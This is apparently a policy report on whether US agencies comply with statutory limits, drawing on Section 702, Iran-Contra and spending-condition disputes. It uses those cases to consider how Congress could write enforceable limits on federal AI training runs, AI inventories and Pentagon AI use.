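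Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, which gives Congress another means of control. Members used the deadlines in 2018 and 2024 to demand new restrictions. In June 2026 Congress let the law lapse, partly because Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved it until March 17, 2027 (Sledge 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). The intelligence director testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the volume collected (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). An expiry date in an AI law would put more pressure on an agency if existing approvals ended on the same day. A renewal bill that the House passed in April would make knowingly breaking the search rules a crime, but the Senate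 voted against taking it up.

### The Boland Amendments and Iran-Contra

In the early 1980s the CIA armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Congress restricted the aid through the Boland Amendments, named after Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. These were spending conditions, clauses in funding laws that forbid using public money for a stated purpose. The 1982 version forbade the CIA and the Pentagon to spend money "for the purpose of" overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The administration kept paying the Contras and said its purpose was to stop arms shipments to El Salvador. In October 1984 Congress responded by barring the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from using any available money to support the Contras' military operations, directly or indirectly.

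The 1984 ban named no enforcer and set no penalty of its own, and prosecutors did not use the Antideficiency Act, which punishes officials who spend money Congress has not provided. The intelligence committees could question officials but depended on them to answer truthfully.

The CIA stopped funding the Contras, although some of its officers still helped them. The work moved to the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and especially to Oliver North, a Marine officer. Foreign governments gave about $34 million, most of it from Saudi Arabia. President Reagan said at a meeting in June 1984 that if the story of the foreign fundraising got out, "we'll all be hanging by our thumbs in front of the White House". North and his partners also sold American missiles to Iran at a markup and spent nearly $4 million of the profits on the Contras.

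The legal argument was that the council's staff were not an agency involved in intelligence activities. A lawyer for the president's Intelligence Oversight Board endorsed this argument in 1985, but council staff had kept the most damaging documents from him. When members of Congress asked about press reports of North's role that summer, National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane replied that nobody on his staff had broken the law. A year later, North denied having such a role in person to the House Intelligence Committee, which dropped the matter.

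The operation became public by accident. In October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane carrying weapons to the Contras and captured an American crew member. A Lebanese magazine revealed the missile sales a month later. North had been shredding papers, but Justice Department lawyers searching his office then found a memo about sending the profits to the Contras.

Three judges appointed an independent prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, under a law that Congress had passed after Watergate. The attorney general could dismiss him only for good cause. Walsh charged 14 people, and 11 pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial. The convictions were for offences such as lying to Congress, destroying documents and cheating on taxes, and none was for breaking the Boland Amendments. Walsh had charged North with conspiring to evade them, but he had to drop that charge because the administration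 would not release the classified documents needed for the trial.

Most of the convictions did not last or had little effect. Appeals courts overturned those of North and of McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, because their testimony to Congress, given under a promise of immunity, might have influenced witnesses. On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, two of whom had not yet stood trial. The only defendant who served a prison sentence was a former CIA officer convicted of tax offences.

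Congress gave the CIA an inspector general whom the Senate must confirm, and in 1991 it tightened the rules on covert action. The president must now approve each operation in writing beforehand, whichever part of the government carries it out. But Congress let the law on independent prosecutors expire in 1999, and the attorney general now appoints special counsels.

The ban still pushed the CIA out of funding the war, and the Contras had to manage on much less than the $100 million Congress gave them when it lifted the ban in 1986. But it failed where its text left room for another office to take over. Slotkin's bill has a similar gap. It restricts only the Department of Defense, so another department could run the same AI searches on protesters without breaking it.

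### Whether the reviewers reduced violations

Between 2016 and 2021, the FBI's reviewers mostly revealed violations without stopping them. Year after year they reported violations, the court criticised the FBI and approved the programme again, and the improper searches continued. Violations fell only after the FBI changed its software and introduced lawyer or supervisor approval for searches. The inspector general found that the FBI made many of these changes in response to court orders and Justice Department instructions. The reviewers deserve much of the credit, because those orders and instructions would not have come if nobody had counted the violations.

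Most of the improvement came from searching less. HSToday's figures from the FBI's first internal audit, from before the 2021 changes, imply that about 18% of the bureau's searches broke the rules. At that rate, the 7,413 searches of 2025 would include about 1,300 improper ones, compared with fewer than 100 at the recent rate of about 1%. Both numbers are a small fraction of 278,000.

Some of the searches no longer being run would probably have been lawful and useful. Justice Department officials told the oversight board's staff that paperwork, constant audits and fear of discipline may discourage people from searching. The officials had also heard that some people read through the data by hand to avoid running a search. If so, part of the drop in searches is only a change of method, and those people may be reading more of Americans' messages than a search would have shown them.

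The reviewers audited the FBI's searches regularly, at first only in samples, but for ten years they missed searches made with a filter. The filter, which was in the FBI's main database from 2014, let users pick one person out of a set of results and read that person's messages. The Justice Department noticed the problem in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that using the filter counted as a new search. The FBI had kept no record of each use, so the total is unknown, and the figure of 5,518 for 2024 leaves these searches out. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, calls this a systematic violation of the 2024 law. The oversight board's staff think the harm was small, because the filter nearly always showed messages that the original search had already found. They are probably right about most uses, but the 2024 law required approval and a written reason for each search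 about an American, and users could run the filter without either.

AI will make this kind of dispute more common. If an analyst asks a language model to summarise everything a set of intercepted messages reveals about one American, the software may never record a search. A law that limits AI surveillance should therefore define the restricted act by what the analyst learns about a person and require a log of every request to the model.

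A reviewer can do little if the agency can get what it needs without the reviewer's approval. The FBI needs the surveillance court's approval every year to keep receiving Section 702 data, so it had to respond when the court objected. But in 2001 the NSA could get what it wanted from telephone companies without going to the court, and once North had foreign donors, he needed neither the CIA's budget nor Congress's permission.

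### What the lawyers stopped

It would count against Posner and Vermeule if an agency gave up a secret programme it wanted because its lawyers thought a statute forbade it. Of these cases, the showdown of March 2004 comes closest. The White House valued the internet collection and stopped it on legal grounds, with no judge involved. But Bush had first overruled the lawyers. He changed his mind when the heads of the Justice Department and the FBI were about to resign in an election year, which he could not have hidden. The lawyers seem to have acted out of respect for the law, while the president seems to have feared the political damage from the resignations. The wiretapping, which most plainly conflicted with the 1978 act, continued.

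Lawyers had less effect when the White House could choose which of them to ask. Yoo worked alone, and the lawyer who cleared North's work saw only a selected file. The FBI's general counsel's office gave sound advice in 2017, but its approval was optional then. After the FBI required a lawyer to approve every batch of searches, reviewers found only a few improper searches in batches, compared with tens of thousands between 2019 and 2021. Auditors also checked these lawyers' approvals, so a careless one was likely to be discovered.

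Government lawyers can help plaintiffs too. In *Clapper*, the Justice Department assured the Supreme Court that it would tell criminal defendants when evidence against them came from Section 702. The solicitor general, who argues the government's cases there, later discovered that prosecutors were not doing this and pressed them to start. Agron Hasbajrami was one of the defendants who then received a notice. A district court eventually held in his case that the FBI needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American, as the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* explains. The government had not adopted that rule, and Congress was still divided over the warrant question in November 2026.

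### The breaches nobody found

All this evidence comes from secrets that got out, so it cannot show how often agencies break the law in secret. Suppose each secret programme that breaks a statute has a 50% chance of becoming public within 20 years. Two known programmes would then suggest about four in total. At 10%, they would suggest about 20. Nobody knows the true chance of exposure. Luck played a large part in exposing both known programmes, one after a missile hit a plane and the other after a lawyer decided to make a phone call.

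The record of obedience is also incomplete. If a lawyer tells a general that a plan is illegal and the general drops it, there is no scandal and usually no public document. Outsiders learned about the refusals of March 2004 largely because the wiretapping had already leaked. So the known cases could make agencies look more or less law-abiding than they are.

Leaks also depend on how many people know. Bush's surveillance programme took four years to reach the newspapers, even though it involved many people. By 2007 the government had cleared about 3,000 for it. A language model can read and sort messages, work that once took hundreds of analysts, so a future programme might involve only a few dozen people. A leak would be less likely, and fewer officials could threaten to resign.

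The Section 702 figures avoid much of this problem. Reviewers check every search that the FBI labels as about an American, so they can report violations as a share of a known total. They still miss searches that the FBI mislabels or that its software does not record. This is a reason for an AI law to require automatic logs that the agency's staff cannot switch off or edit, and to give someone outside the agency the right to read them.

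## Whether agencies keep to limits on spending

An agency finds it harder to hide a payment than a search of intercepted messages. An official has to sign the contract, the Treasury has to release the money, and an auditor can look up both years later. Congress also renews most funding every year, so it can punish an agency without going to court. Legislators who distrust an agency therefore often forbid it to spend money on a particular activity, as they did with military aid to the Contras in 1984. They could also forbid agencies to spend money on certain uses of AI.

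### The Antideficiency Act

The Antideficiency Act forbids federal officials to spend, or commit the government to spend, more than Congress has made available. If Congress bars an agency from spending any of its money on a certain purpose, the amount available for that purpose is zero, so the GAO treats any spending on it as a violation of the Act.

An official who breaks the act can face suspension without pay or dismissal. Breaking it knowingly and wilfully is a felony punishable by up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The criminal penalty is more than a century old, but prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone under it.

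Agencies must report their own violations to the president and Congress. In October 2024, the Labor Department reported that it had spent $498,095 in September 2017 without first giving Congress a notice that the law required. The usual time limit for a prosecution had passed about two years earlier. This was one of the fiscal 2025 reports that the GAO compiled, three of which concerned breaches of statutory restrictions. The reports show that agencies sometimes disclose their violations, but not how many violations agencies never noticed or chose not to report.

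### What a GAO finding compels

The GAO issues decisions to tell Congress how it reads the law, but agencies are free to disagree. In 2006 the Education Department rejected two GAO findings that it had broken the Antideficiency Act, one of them over a prepackaged news story. *Department of Education* (2006) records that the GAO found the department's reasons unpersuasive, but the dispute went no further. The GAO also declines to rule on whether statutes are constitutional, so it leaves agencies' constitutional objections unanswered.

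In April 2011, Congress barred the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and NASA from using their money to cooperate bilaterally with China in any way. Representative Frank Wolf wrote the clause, now known as the Wolf Amendment. Three weeks later, the office's director, John Holdren, met China's science minister, spoke at a larger economic summit and hosted a dinner for Chinese officials. Armstrong (2011), in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, puts the cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

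The office argued that the president may choose who conducts diplomacy for him, and did not deny doing what the clause forbade. The Justice Department agreed with the office in *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011), adding that Congress cannot use a funding condition to control a presidential power it cannot control directly. On October 11, the GAO found a violation. SpaceNews reported that Wolf had asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren to account, but the department's own lawyers had already advised that the meetings were lawful.

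Congress punished the office by cutting its budget. According to Physics Today, a House committee voted to reduce the office's funding from $6.6 million to $3 million, complaining of its "disregard" for the ban. The final figure was about $4.5 million, a cut of roughly $2.1 million for a $3,500 breach.

The Pentagon faced milder consequences in 2014. Its funding law barred it from transferring a Guantánamo prisoner abroad unless the defense secretary had notified Congress at least 30 days earlier. On May 31 it sent five prisoners to Qatar in exchange for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl, whom the Taliban had captured, and dated its notices to Congress the same day. The GAO's *Department of Defense* (2014) found on August 21 that the Pentagon had unlawfully spent $988,400.

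The Pentagon had told the GAO that a missing notice did not make the transfer unlawful. The GAO replied that this reading would make the notice requirement meaningless. The Pentagon also argued that the requirement was unconstitutional in this case because waiting would have interfered with the president's duty to protect a soldier's life. According to The Spokesman-Review's *GAO lawyer*, a Pentagon spokesman said the Justice Department also considered the exchange lawful. The House passed a resolution condemning the transfer, but no official was prosecuted.

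In 2019 the White House and Congress had the opposite dispute, over money the White House refused to spend. Congress had passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after President Nixon withheld funds from programmes he disliked. The act lets a president delay spending for a few reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, but not because he disagrees with the policy. In the summer of 2019 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, blocked about $214 million of military aid to Ukraine. OMB did this by adding footnotes to nine documents that controlled when the Pentagon could use the money.

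The GAO ruled on January 16, 2020, that OMB had broken the law by withholding the aid for a policy reason (*Office of Management and Budget*, 2020). The ruling came too late to free any money, because political exposure had already led the White House to release the aid the previous September, within days of the House opening an investigation. OMB later wrote to the GAO that giving it full disclosure was "not part of the proper balance of power" between the branches (OMB, 2021).

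In 2022 the GAO found no violation in the handling of other aid to Ukraine, because Congress had given the president much more discretion over it (Government Executive, 2022). An AI limit that gives an agency discretion would be similarly hard to violate.

### Conditions that agencies obey

Congress writes hundreds of conditions into its spending laws each year, and few lead to a public dispute. Nobody seems to have measured how often agencies comply. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (Bagenstos, 2026) suggests why they usually would: agency lawyers and budget officers hold their colleagues to what Congress expected because they fear cuts or tighter conditions the next year. On this account, courts play little part in compliance, and a GAO finding matters because legislators learn from it which agencies to punish.

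Several long-standing conditions fit the explanation. NASA is under the same China ban as the science office and has mostly kept to it. In 2013 its staff turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system, although Wolf himself said the law did not require this. Later versions of the clause allow some contact if the agency first certifies to Congress that the contact poses no security risk. When China offered Moon rock samples to foreign researchers in 2023, NASA made that certification before letting scientists it funds apply. NASA depends on Congress for more than $20 billion a year, while Holdren's small office could rely on the president's authority over diplomacy.

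An agency that fears the budget committees can also do more than the law requires. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and took away $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on firearm research. The ban did not cover research, but the agency funded almost no studies of gun violence for more than 20 years.

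Compliance is better evidence that spending limits work when an agency's leaders openly disliked the limit. Since the 1970s Congress has barred Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, from paying for most abortions. Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden all complied, although they supported abortion rights. Obama also obeyed the Guantánamo ban that Huq cites, although his administration did not give Congress the required notice before the Bergdahl exchange.

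The Justice Department resisted one spending condition before complying with it. Since December 2014 Congress has barred the department from spending money to stop states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws. The department read this narrowly and kept prosecuting growers and sellers, until the Ninth Circuit ruled in 2016 that defendants who had followed state law could block their own prosecutions. The next year Attorney General Jeff Sessions asked Congress to drop the condition, which suggests he did not feel free to ignore it.

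In each of these cases, someone outside the agency would have noticed a breach, such as the doctor billing Medicaid or the defendant on trial. Agencies' compliance also depends on Congress being willing to retaliate, and since 2025 its majority has done little.

### Money withheld since 2025

The Impoundment Control Act lets a president freeze funding for 45 days after asking Congress to cancel it. If Congress does not pass a bill cancelling the funding by then, he must release it. The second Trump administration often froze funds without sending a request. In 2025 the GAO found that the National Institutes of Health had unlawfully withheld research money during a period when it cancelled more than 1,800 grants, according to Axios (2025). The GAO also found that money had been unlawfully withheld from a $5 billion programme for electric-vehicle chargers. In October 2026 it found that the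 health department had unlawfully withheld $78 million from a smaller research agency, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*.

Congress provided $137 million for wind energy in 2025, but the Energy Department allocated $29.8 million and diverted funds to energy sources that its secretary preferred. The GAO told the department to report an Antideficiency Act violation for any spending above the permitted amounts, according to the lawmakers' statement in EIN Presswire's *GAO Investigation Requested by Murray, Kaptur Confirms Energy Department Illegally Steered Funding*.

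The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in May 2025 that it would help with inquiries into agency spending only when they did not interfere with the president's agenda, according to Migrant Insider's *DHS Mass Layoffs Pass Legal Muster*. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called the GAO "hyper partisan", but its recent decisions don't support that. Of ten listed in the GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, four found a violation, four found none and two were mixed.

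The administration has also used the 45-day freeze to cancel spending. In a *pocket rescission*, the president sends his request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are up. Trump cancelled $4.9 billion of foreign aid this way in 2025. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended and with the House in recess, he did the same with about $810 million for refugee services, education and other programmes.

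The GAO took only four days to conclude, in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), that the president may not hold the money until it expires. The Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee also called the move illegal. But Republican leaders had already refused to write a ban on late requests into law, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*. If Congress punishes violations mainly through next year's budget, a president whose party controls Congress may have little to fear.

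### How naming one enforcer can exclude others

The Impoundment Control Act lets the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), enforce it by suing to make an agency release money. The Comptroller General has sued only once, in 1975, and ended the case after the government released the funds. In 2025, when the GAO had already found several violations, a GAO spokesperson called a lawsuit a "last resort" (MeriTalk).

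The power to sue is also poorly suited to stopping a pocket rescission. The Comptroller General must notify Congress and wait 25 days of its session before suing, so a request to cancel funds sent five days before they expire leaves no time. The administration could also challenge the power itself by arguing that suing an agency is an executive act. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that the Comptroller General may not exercise executive power, because Congress can remove him.

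Organisations that lose money have a much stronger motive to sue. Two nonprofit groups sued after Trump froze foreign aid in January 2025, and a judge ordered the government to pay nearly $2 billion. In August a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 that the groups "lack a cause of action" and that only the GAO could challenge the withholding, according to TRT World's *US appeals court allows Trump to cut billions in foreign aid*. The court amended its opinion later that month, leaving room for a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the trial judge issued a new order. On September 26 the Supreme Court suspended that order. It thought the government was likely to show that the Impoundment Control Act ruled out such suits.

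When a statute gives one party a right to sue, courts often infer that Congress meant to bar others from suing. In 1984, for example, the Supreme Court barred consumers from challenging federal milk-price orders because the statute provided a procedure for milk dealers but none for consumers.

Before the 1974 act took effect, states and cities had sued the Nixon administration over withheld money and usually won. Congress passed the act to restrain presidents further, and included a clause saying that it should not affect anyone's claims in a lawsuit over impoundment. Yet fifty years later, the weak enforcer that the act added became a reason for courts to reject the kind of lawsuit that had usually succeeded before it.

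An AI statute could create the same problem. If Congress made an inspector general the only enforcer of a limit on an agency's AI, the government could argue that nobody else may sue. People the agency harmed might then be worse off than under Slotkin's bill, which names no enforcer and so leaves the Administrative Procedure Act available. The general clause in the 1974 act was evidently not clear enough to prevent this, so Congress could give injured people an express right to sue and state that this right is in addition to every other remedy.

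The courts have not settled the question. The Supreme Court's order was temporary and relied on the president's authority over foreign affairs, while the 2026 cancellation is mostly domestic. Seven states, a group of housing organisations and an association of education grantees have sued over the cancellation. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reports that one judge paused the expiry of $56 million in housing grants. The Environmental Protection Agency had cancelled nonprofits' grants under a $20 billion climate programme, and in August 2026 the full appeals court in Washington sided with the nonprofits. Six of the ten judges thought the agency had probably broken the law, but the court delayed the effect of its ruling so that the agency could go to the Supreme Court (Los Angeles Times, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*,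 2026).

### When an agency spends on something forbidden

The Impoundment Control Act covers money that an agency withholds. It does not cover money that an agency spends on a forbidden purpose, so judges have less reason to dismiss private lawsuits over such spending. In October 2026, two judges enforced spending limits within days of each other.

A judge halted a reorganisation of the Department of Agriculture that would have closed offices and forced staff to move. Unions had sued under a condition that restricted spending on reorganisations unless congressional committees approved. Both sides agreed that the committees' power to approve exceptions was unconstitutional, and the department argued that it could therefore go ahead. The judge kept the restriction and dropped only the exceptions, according to RedState's *USDA Overhaul Put on Hold As Judge Sides With Congress* (2026). His order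 was temporary, and the condition was due to expire on December 11.

In the other case, the Department of Homeland Security had spent $20 million of border-security money on television advertisements that praised Trump before the midterm elections. The plaintiffs included a Democratic candidate, who had standing because the advertisements could put her side at a disadvantage. RedState's *Federal Judge Throws a Wrench Into Trump's $20 Million Ad Blitz* (2026) reports that the administration did not contest the claim about the spending limits at that stage, but argued instead that the plaintiffs lacked standing and that the department was about to stop paying for the advertisements.

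| Breach or alleged breach | Sum | Who ruled, and how soon | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with Chinese officials, 2011 | $3,500 | GAO, 158 days after the first meeting | None directly; Congress cut the office's budget by about a third |
| Prisoner exchange for Bergdahl, 2014 | $988,400 | GAO, 82 days | No penalty |
| Aid to Ukraine, 2019 | About $214 million | GAO, about 175 days | None; the White House had already released the money |
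| Pocket rescission, 2026 | About $810 million | GAO, 4 days | None directly; a judge separately paused the expiry of $56 million |
| Television advertisements, 2026 | $20 million | Judge, 21 days after the purchase order | Stopped further spending, after broadcasts worth an estimated $15.4 million |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) achieved no more by ruling quickly than by ruling slowly. The judge could order the department to stop, but about three-quarters of the money had already been spent on airtime.

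### A ban on paying for large training runs

Suppose Congress adds a clause to an annual spending law barring the use of its funds to train an AI model with more than 10^27 computing operations. The Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers, wants to train one anyway.

An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a run of 10^27 operations would need about 700 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $1.4 billion and occupy 100,000 chips for more than nine months. Newer chips would lower the cost, but an agency would still find the bill harder to hide than a small expense such as a dinner.

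The clause would probably have the most effect before the run began. A contracting officer would have to approve the spending and would ask a lawyer first. If the department rented the chips, the cloud provider's lawyers would read the clause too, because a company that knowingly signs an unlawful contract may not get paid. If they all thought the clause clearly applied, the project might well end there, as NASA's contacts with China often did.

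The department's lawyers could also look for a way around the clause. It forbids paying for training, so the department might let a company train the model at the company's own expense and then buy access to it. The department might use money appropriated under a different law, much as North turned to foreign donors. Or it might divide the work into two runs of 6 × 10^26 operations and argue that each produced a separate model. Congress could close these gaps by extending the clause to money from any source, purchases of models above the threshold, and all the computing that goes into a model.

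If the department broke the clause, payment records would show $1.4 billion spent on computing, but not whether it went to one training run or to fifty smaller ones. The GAO would need the laboratory's logs to find out, and OMB might refuse to hand them over. If the GAO got the logs and worked at the pace it did in 2011 or 2014, it could issue a finding three to five months into the run. It would treat the whole sum as a breach of the Antideficiency Act, because no money was legally available for the run. The department would then have to report the breach, but the finding would not stop the run.

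The record of the past century suggests that a prosecution would be unlikely. The department could make it even less likely by getting an opinion from the Justice Department that the clause was unconstitutional or did not apply. The constitutional argument would be weak for a civilian science project and stronger if the Pentagon were training the model for use in a war.

A private plaintiff could ask a judge to order an agency to stop the spending, but would first have to show an injury. The agriculture employees faced a forced move and the candidate faced hostile advertising, but a training run does not obviously harm anyone in particular. The best plaintiff might be a company that sells a competing model or that lost the contract. A chamber of Congress might also sue. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let the House challenge Trump's spending on a border wall, but the Supreme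 Court later set that ruling aside because the dispute had ended.

The remaining remedy is to cut the next budget, which Congress can do more easily to a small office than to a large department. Congress cut the budget of Holdren's office by 600 times the sum misspent. At that rate, the department would lose $840 billion, many times its entire budget. Even a proportionate cut would be difficult, because the laboratories employ thousands of people in the districts of members who would have to vote for it.

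By then the model would exist, but Congress could reduce its value by also forbidding the use of any money to run, copy or further train a model that an agency had built in breach of the clause. Each month's payment for electricity would then be a new violation, and another official would have to approve it.

Congress could also require the department to send it a signed estimate of how many computing operations a large training run will use before committing any money to the run, much as NASA must certify its contacts with China. A knowingly false estimate would be a separate crime, and prosecutors sometimes charge officials with lying, as Walsh did after Iran-Contra.

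## How US agencies have treated statutory duties and limits on AI

Congress has passed few limits on what federal agencies may do with AI. It has mostly required them to publish lists of their AI uses, which takes some staff time but doesn't prohibit any use. Most large agencies have published a list, but few of the lists that auditors checked were complete, and the Small Business Administration published none until 2026. The Pentagon is exempt from publishing a list. The limits on its use of AI in weapons come largely from its own directive, and when one supplier insisted on stricter limits, the Pentagon blacklisted it.

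### The duty to publish an inventory

In December 2020 President Trump ordered agencies to keep inventories of their current and planned uses of AI, apart from classified and sensitive ones. Two years later Congress put the duty into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which requires agencies to share their inventories with each other and publish them. The Act sets no penalty for failing to do so. Agencies send their inventories to the Office of Management and Budget, which writes the instructions for compiling them and, like the agencies, answers to the president.

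The best baseline is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 uses of AI for fiscal 2022, only about 200 of which were in operation. The other three said they had none. Five of the 20 inventories were complete, and the rest had gaps or errors, such as leaving out what stage a project had reached. Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

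The auditors made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and 15 of the recommendations were for an agency to fix its inventory. The GAO's page for the audit lists four recommendations as implemented and 31 as open, including all 15 about inventories. Its notes on them date from 2024, so some agencies may have made progress since. But GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covered nine of the 15 agencies, reported that all nine inventory recommendations were still open that July.

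An agency may have taken some steps on a recommendation that is still open. The Department of Veterans Affairs sent the auditors its 2023 inventory, which still lacked required information. The Transportation Department sent one that followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't supply a copy.

A closed recommendation does not guarantee lasting change either. In one of the four, the GAO asked OMB to publish a plan for its AI guidance. The GAO accepted President Biden's October 2023 executive order as meeting that request, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

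In its 2025 report, the GAO counted 571 AI uses in the inventories of 11 agencies for 2023 and 1,110 for 2024. Uses of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) rose from 32 to 282. The GAO still found duplicate entries and empty fields, and considered the data good enough only for a general overview. The Energy Department and NASA both listed fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023, which their officials attributed to new guidance that clarified what counted as research and development. A shorter inventory therefore may not mean that an agency has changed how it uses AI.

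The duty to publish lists of AI software has probably changed behaviour, since 20 agencies would be unlikely to compile them unprompted. But it is an easy test of compliance, because an agency that lists its chatbots and image classifiers usually gives up nothing it wanted. Even perfect compliance would be weak evidence that the same agency would obey a ban on a tool it valued. The poor compliance of so many agencies is more informative, because they had so little reason to resist.

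### Five years without a list

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and helps them win government contracts, is the clearest case of failure. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026) describes what went wrong.

In 2021 the agency began using machine learning to look for fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. It should have listed the tool, but for 2021 through 2023 officials believed they had nothing to report. They had asked about AI only within the office of the chief information officer, and the tool belonged to another part of the agency.

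In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for staff to report AI uses, and it compiled an internal list of 21. The agency promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but none appeared. Officials later couldn't tell the auditors why, or whether the agency had sent the list to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

In March 2025 the SBA paused all its AI uses while new managers reviewed them. It did not publish an inventory until March 12, 2026, more than five years after Trump's order and more than three after the Act. The inventory listed seven projects, all at an early stage and none yet available to ordinary users. By then, the 21 uses on the 2024 list had been paused, had been shut down or had never started, so the public learned about the agency's AI only after most of it had stopped.

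The SBA seems to have lost track of the duty, and nothing in this account suggests that it wanted to hide anything. In February 2026 it was still working out who should be responsible for the inventory. Neither Posner and Vermeule nor Goldsmith says much about this kind of failure. A drafter could reduce the risk with little added burden by requiring a named official to sign each inventory, including one that reports no uses, and to state which offices they asked.

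The GAO began its audit in September 2024, and a year later SBA officials told the GAO that they intended to publish an inventory. But OMB had also set a deadline for 2025 inventories, so it isn't clear whether the audit or the deadline prompted the agency to act. The GAO recommended written procedures for future inventories. The SBA agreed, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the recommendation as open.

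Some members of Congress have responded by proposing more legislation. The House has passed the *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026*, which would require the SBA to report on its use of AI. Another bill in Congress would order the SBA to carry out the GAO's recommendation and to send two committees a plan within 45 days. Either bill would repeat much of what an earlier statute already required of the SBA, though the 45-day deadline would at least let the committees know when the plan was overdue.

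### What the inventories leave out

The Department of Defense is exempt from the public inventory. Trump's order also left classified and sensitive uses out of civilian agencies' inventories. The public therefore gets the least information about uses such as surveillance and targeting, where Slotkin and other legislators most want limits.

For civilian agencies, OMB has added rules that go beyond listing. An April 2025 memorandum requires them to identify "high-impact" uses, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit or that affect someone's civil liberties. Before deploying one, the agency must assess its effects and follow minimum safeguards. But the agency decides whether a use is high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary. A president can change these rules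 without Congress, and the April 2025 memorandum replaced one that the Biden administration had issued about a year earlier.

The Act requires the inventories only through 2027. OMB's guidance has no end date, so agencies may keep publishing them after that, but only for as long as OMB wants them to.

Even a complete inventory would be of limited use to someone an agency had harmed. Immigration agents arrested Nain Vasquez Gonzalez after using facial recognition. He could have learned from an inventory that such software existed, but he needed the arrest records and a judge to find out that an agent had used it on him.

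The inventories might be easier to enforce in court than most duties on agencies, because the Act requires agencies to make them public. A researcher who wanted a missing inventory could argue, as the voters did in the Supreme Court's 1998 case, that being denied the information was an injury. The agency could reply that the Act requires publication only "to the extent practicable". It could also publish a poor inventory during the lawsuit and ask the judge to dismiss the case.

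### What binds the Pentagon now

No statute forbids the Pentagon to build or use autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

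The department can also rewrite the directive. A 2023 statute requires the secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of changing it, but Congress has no vote on the change. A secretary could drop the human-judgment rule by signing a new version, and the armed services committees might not learn about it until a month later.

Surveillance is different because the Constitution and statutes limit it. The Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs wiretaps whatever software the analyst uses. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise rights such as free speech, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. The department also has its own manual for intelligence work, which the executive can revise.

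These laws mostly regulate how an agency collects and keeps information, rather than how it analyses what it already has. They also leave agencies room to buy information. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator it did not think it needed a warrant to buy phone-location data from commercial brokers. When analysts had to read such data by hand, the cost of their time limited how many people they could follow. A language model removes much of that limit without changing the legal position.

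### Four proposals to turn policy into law

In 2026 senators proposed putting some of these rules into statute. The table compares three Democrats' bills, as MeriTalk and Liang describe them, with the defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June.

| Proposal | What it would forbid or restrict | Main checks on the department |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin, March) | AI launching or detonating nuclear weapons; profiling people in the US without an individual legal basis; lethal autonomous force without appropriate human judgment | Notice to Congress when the secretary waives the weapons ban |
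| HALO Act (Schiff, June) | Force without a designated human commander in ultimate control; removing humans from nuclear decisions; profiling people solely for constitutionally protected activity; acquiring personal data in breach of federal privacy protections | Records of targeting decisions; internal reviews of weapons; protected whistleblowers |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand, June) | AI in the use and targeting of nuclear weapons, in domestic surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons | Senior officials' approval for "high-consequence actions" |
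| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon; autonomous weapons that operators cannot supervise or stop | The department's existing review process; its testing office; a repository of failures and near misses |

Under all four, people who work for the department make the first judgment about compliance. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act gives outsiders the best chance of learning about a breach, because it would require records and protect staff who reveal what is in them. It would also cover intelligence and logistical support that the Pentagon gives to other agencies. This would partly close the gap in Slotkin's bill, which does not cover other departments, though another department could still do the work without the Pentagon's support.

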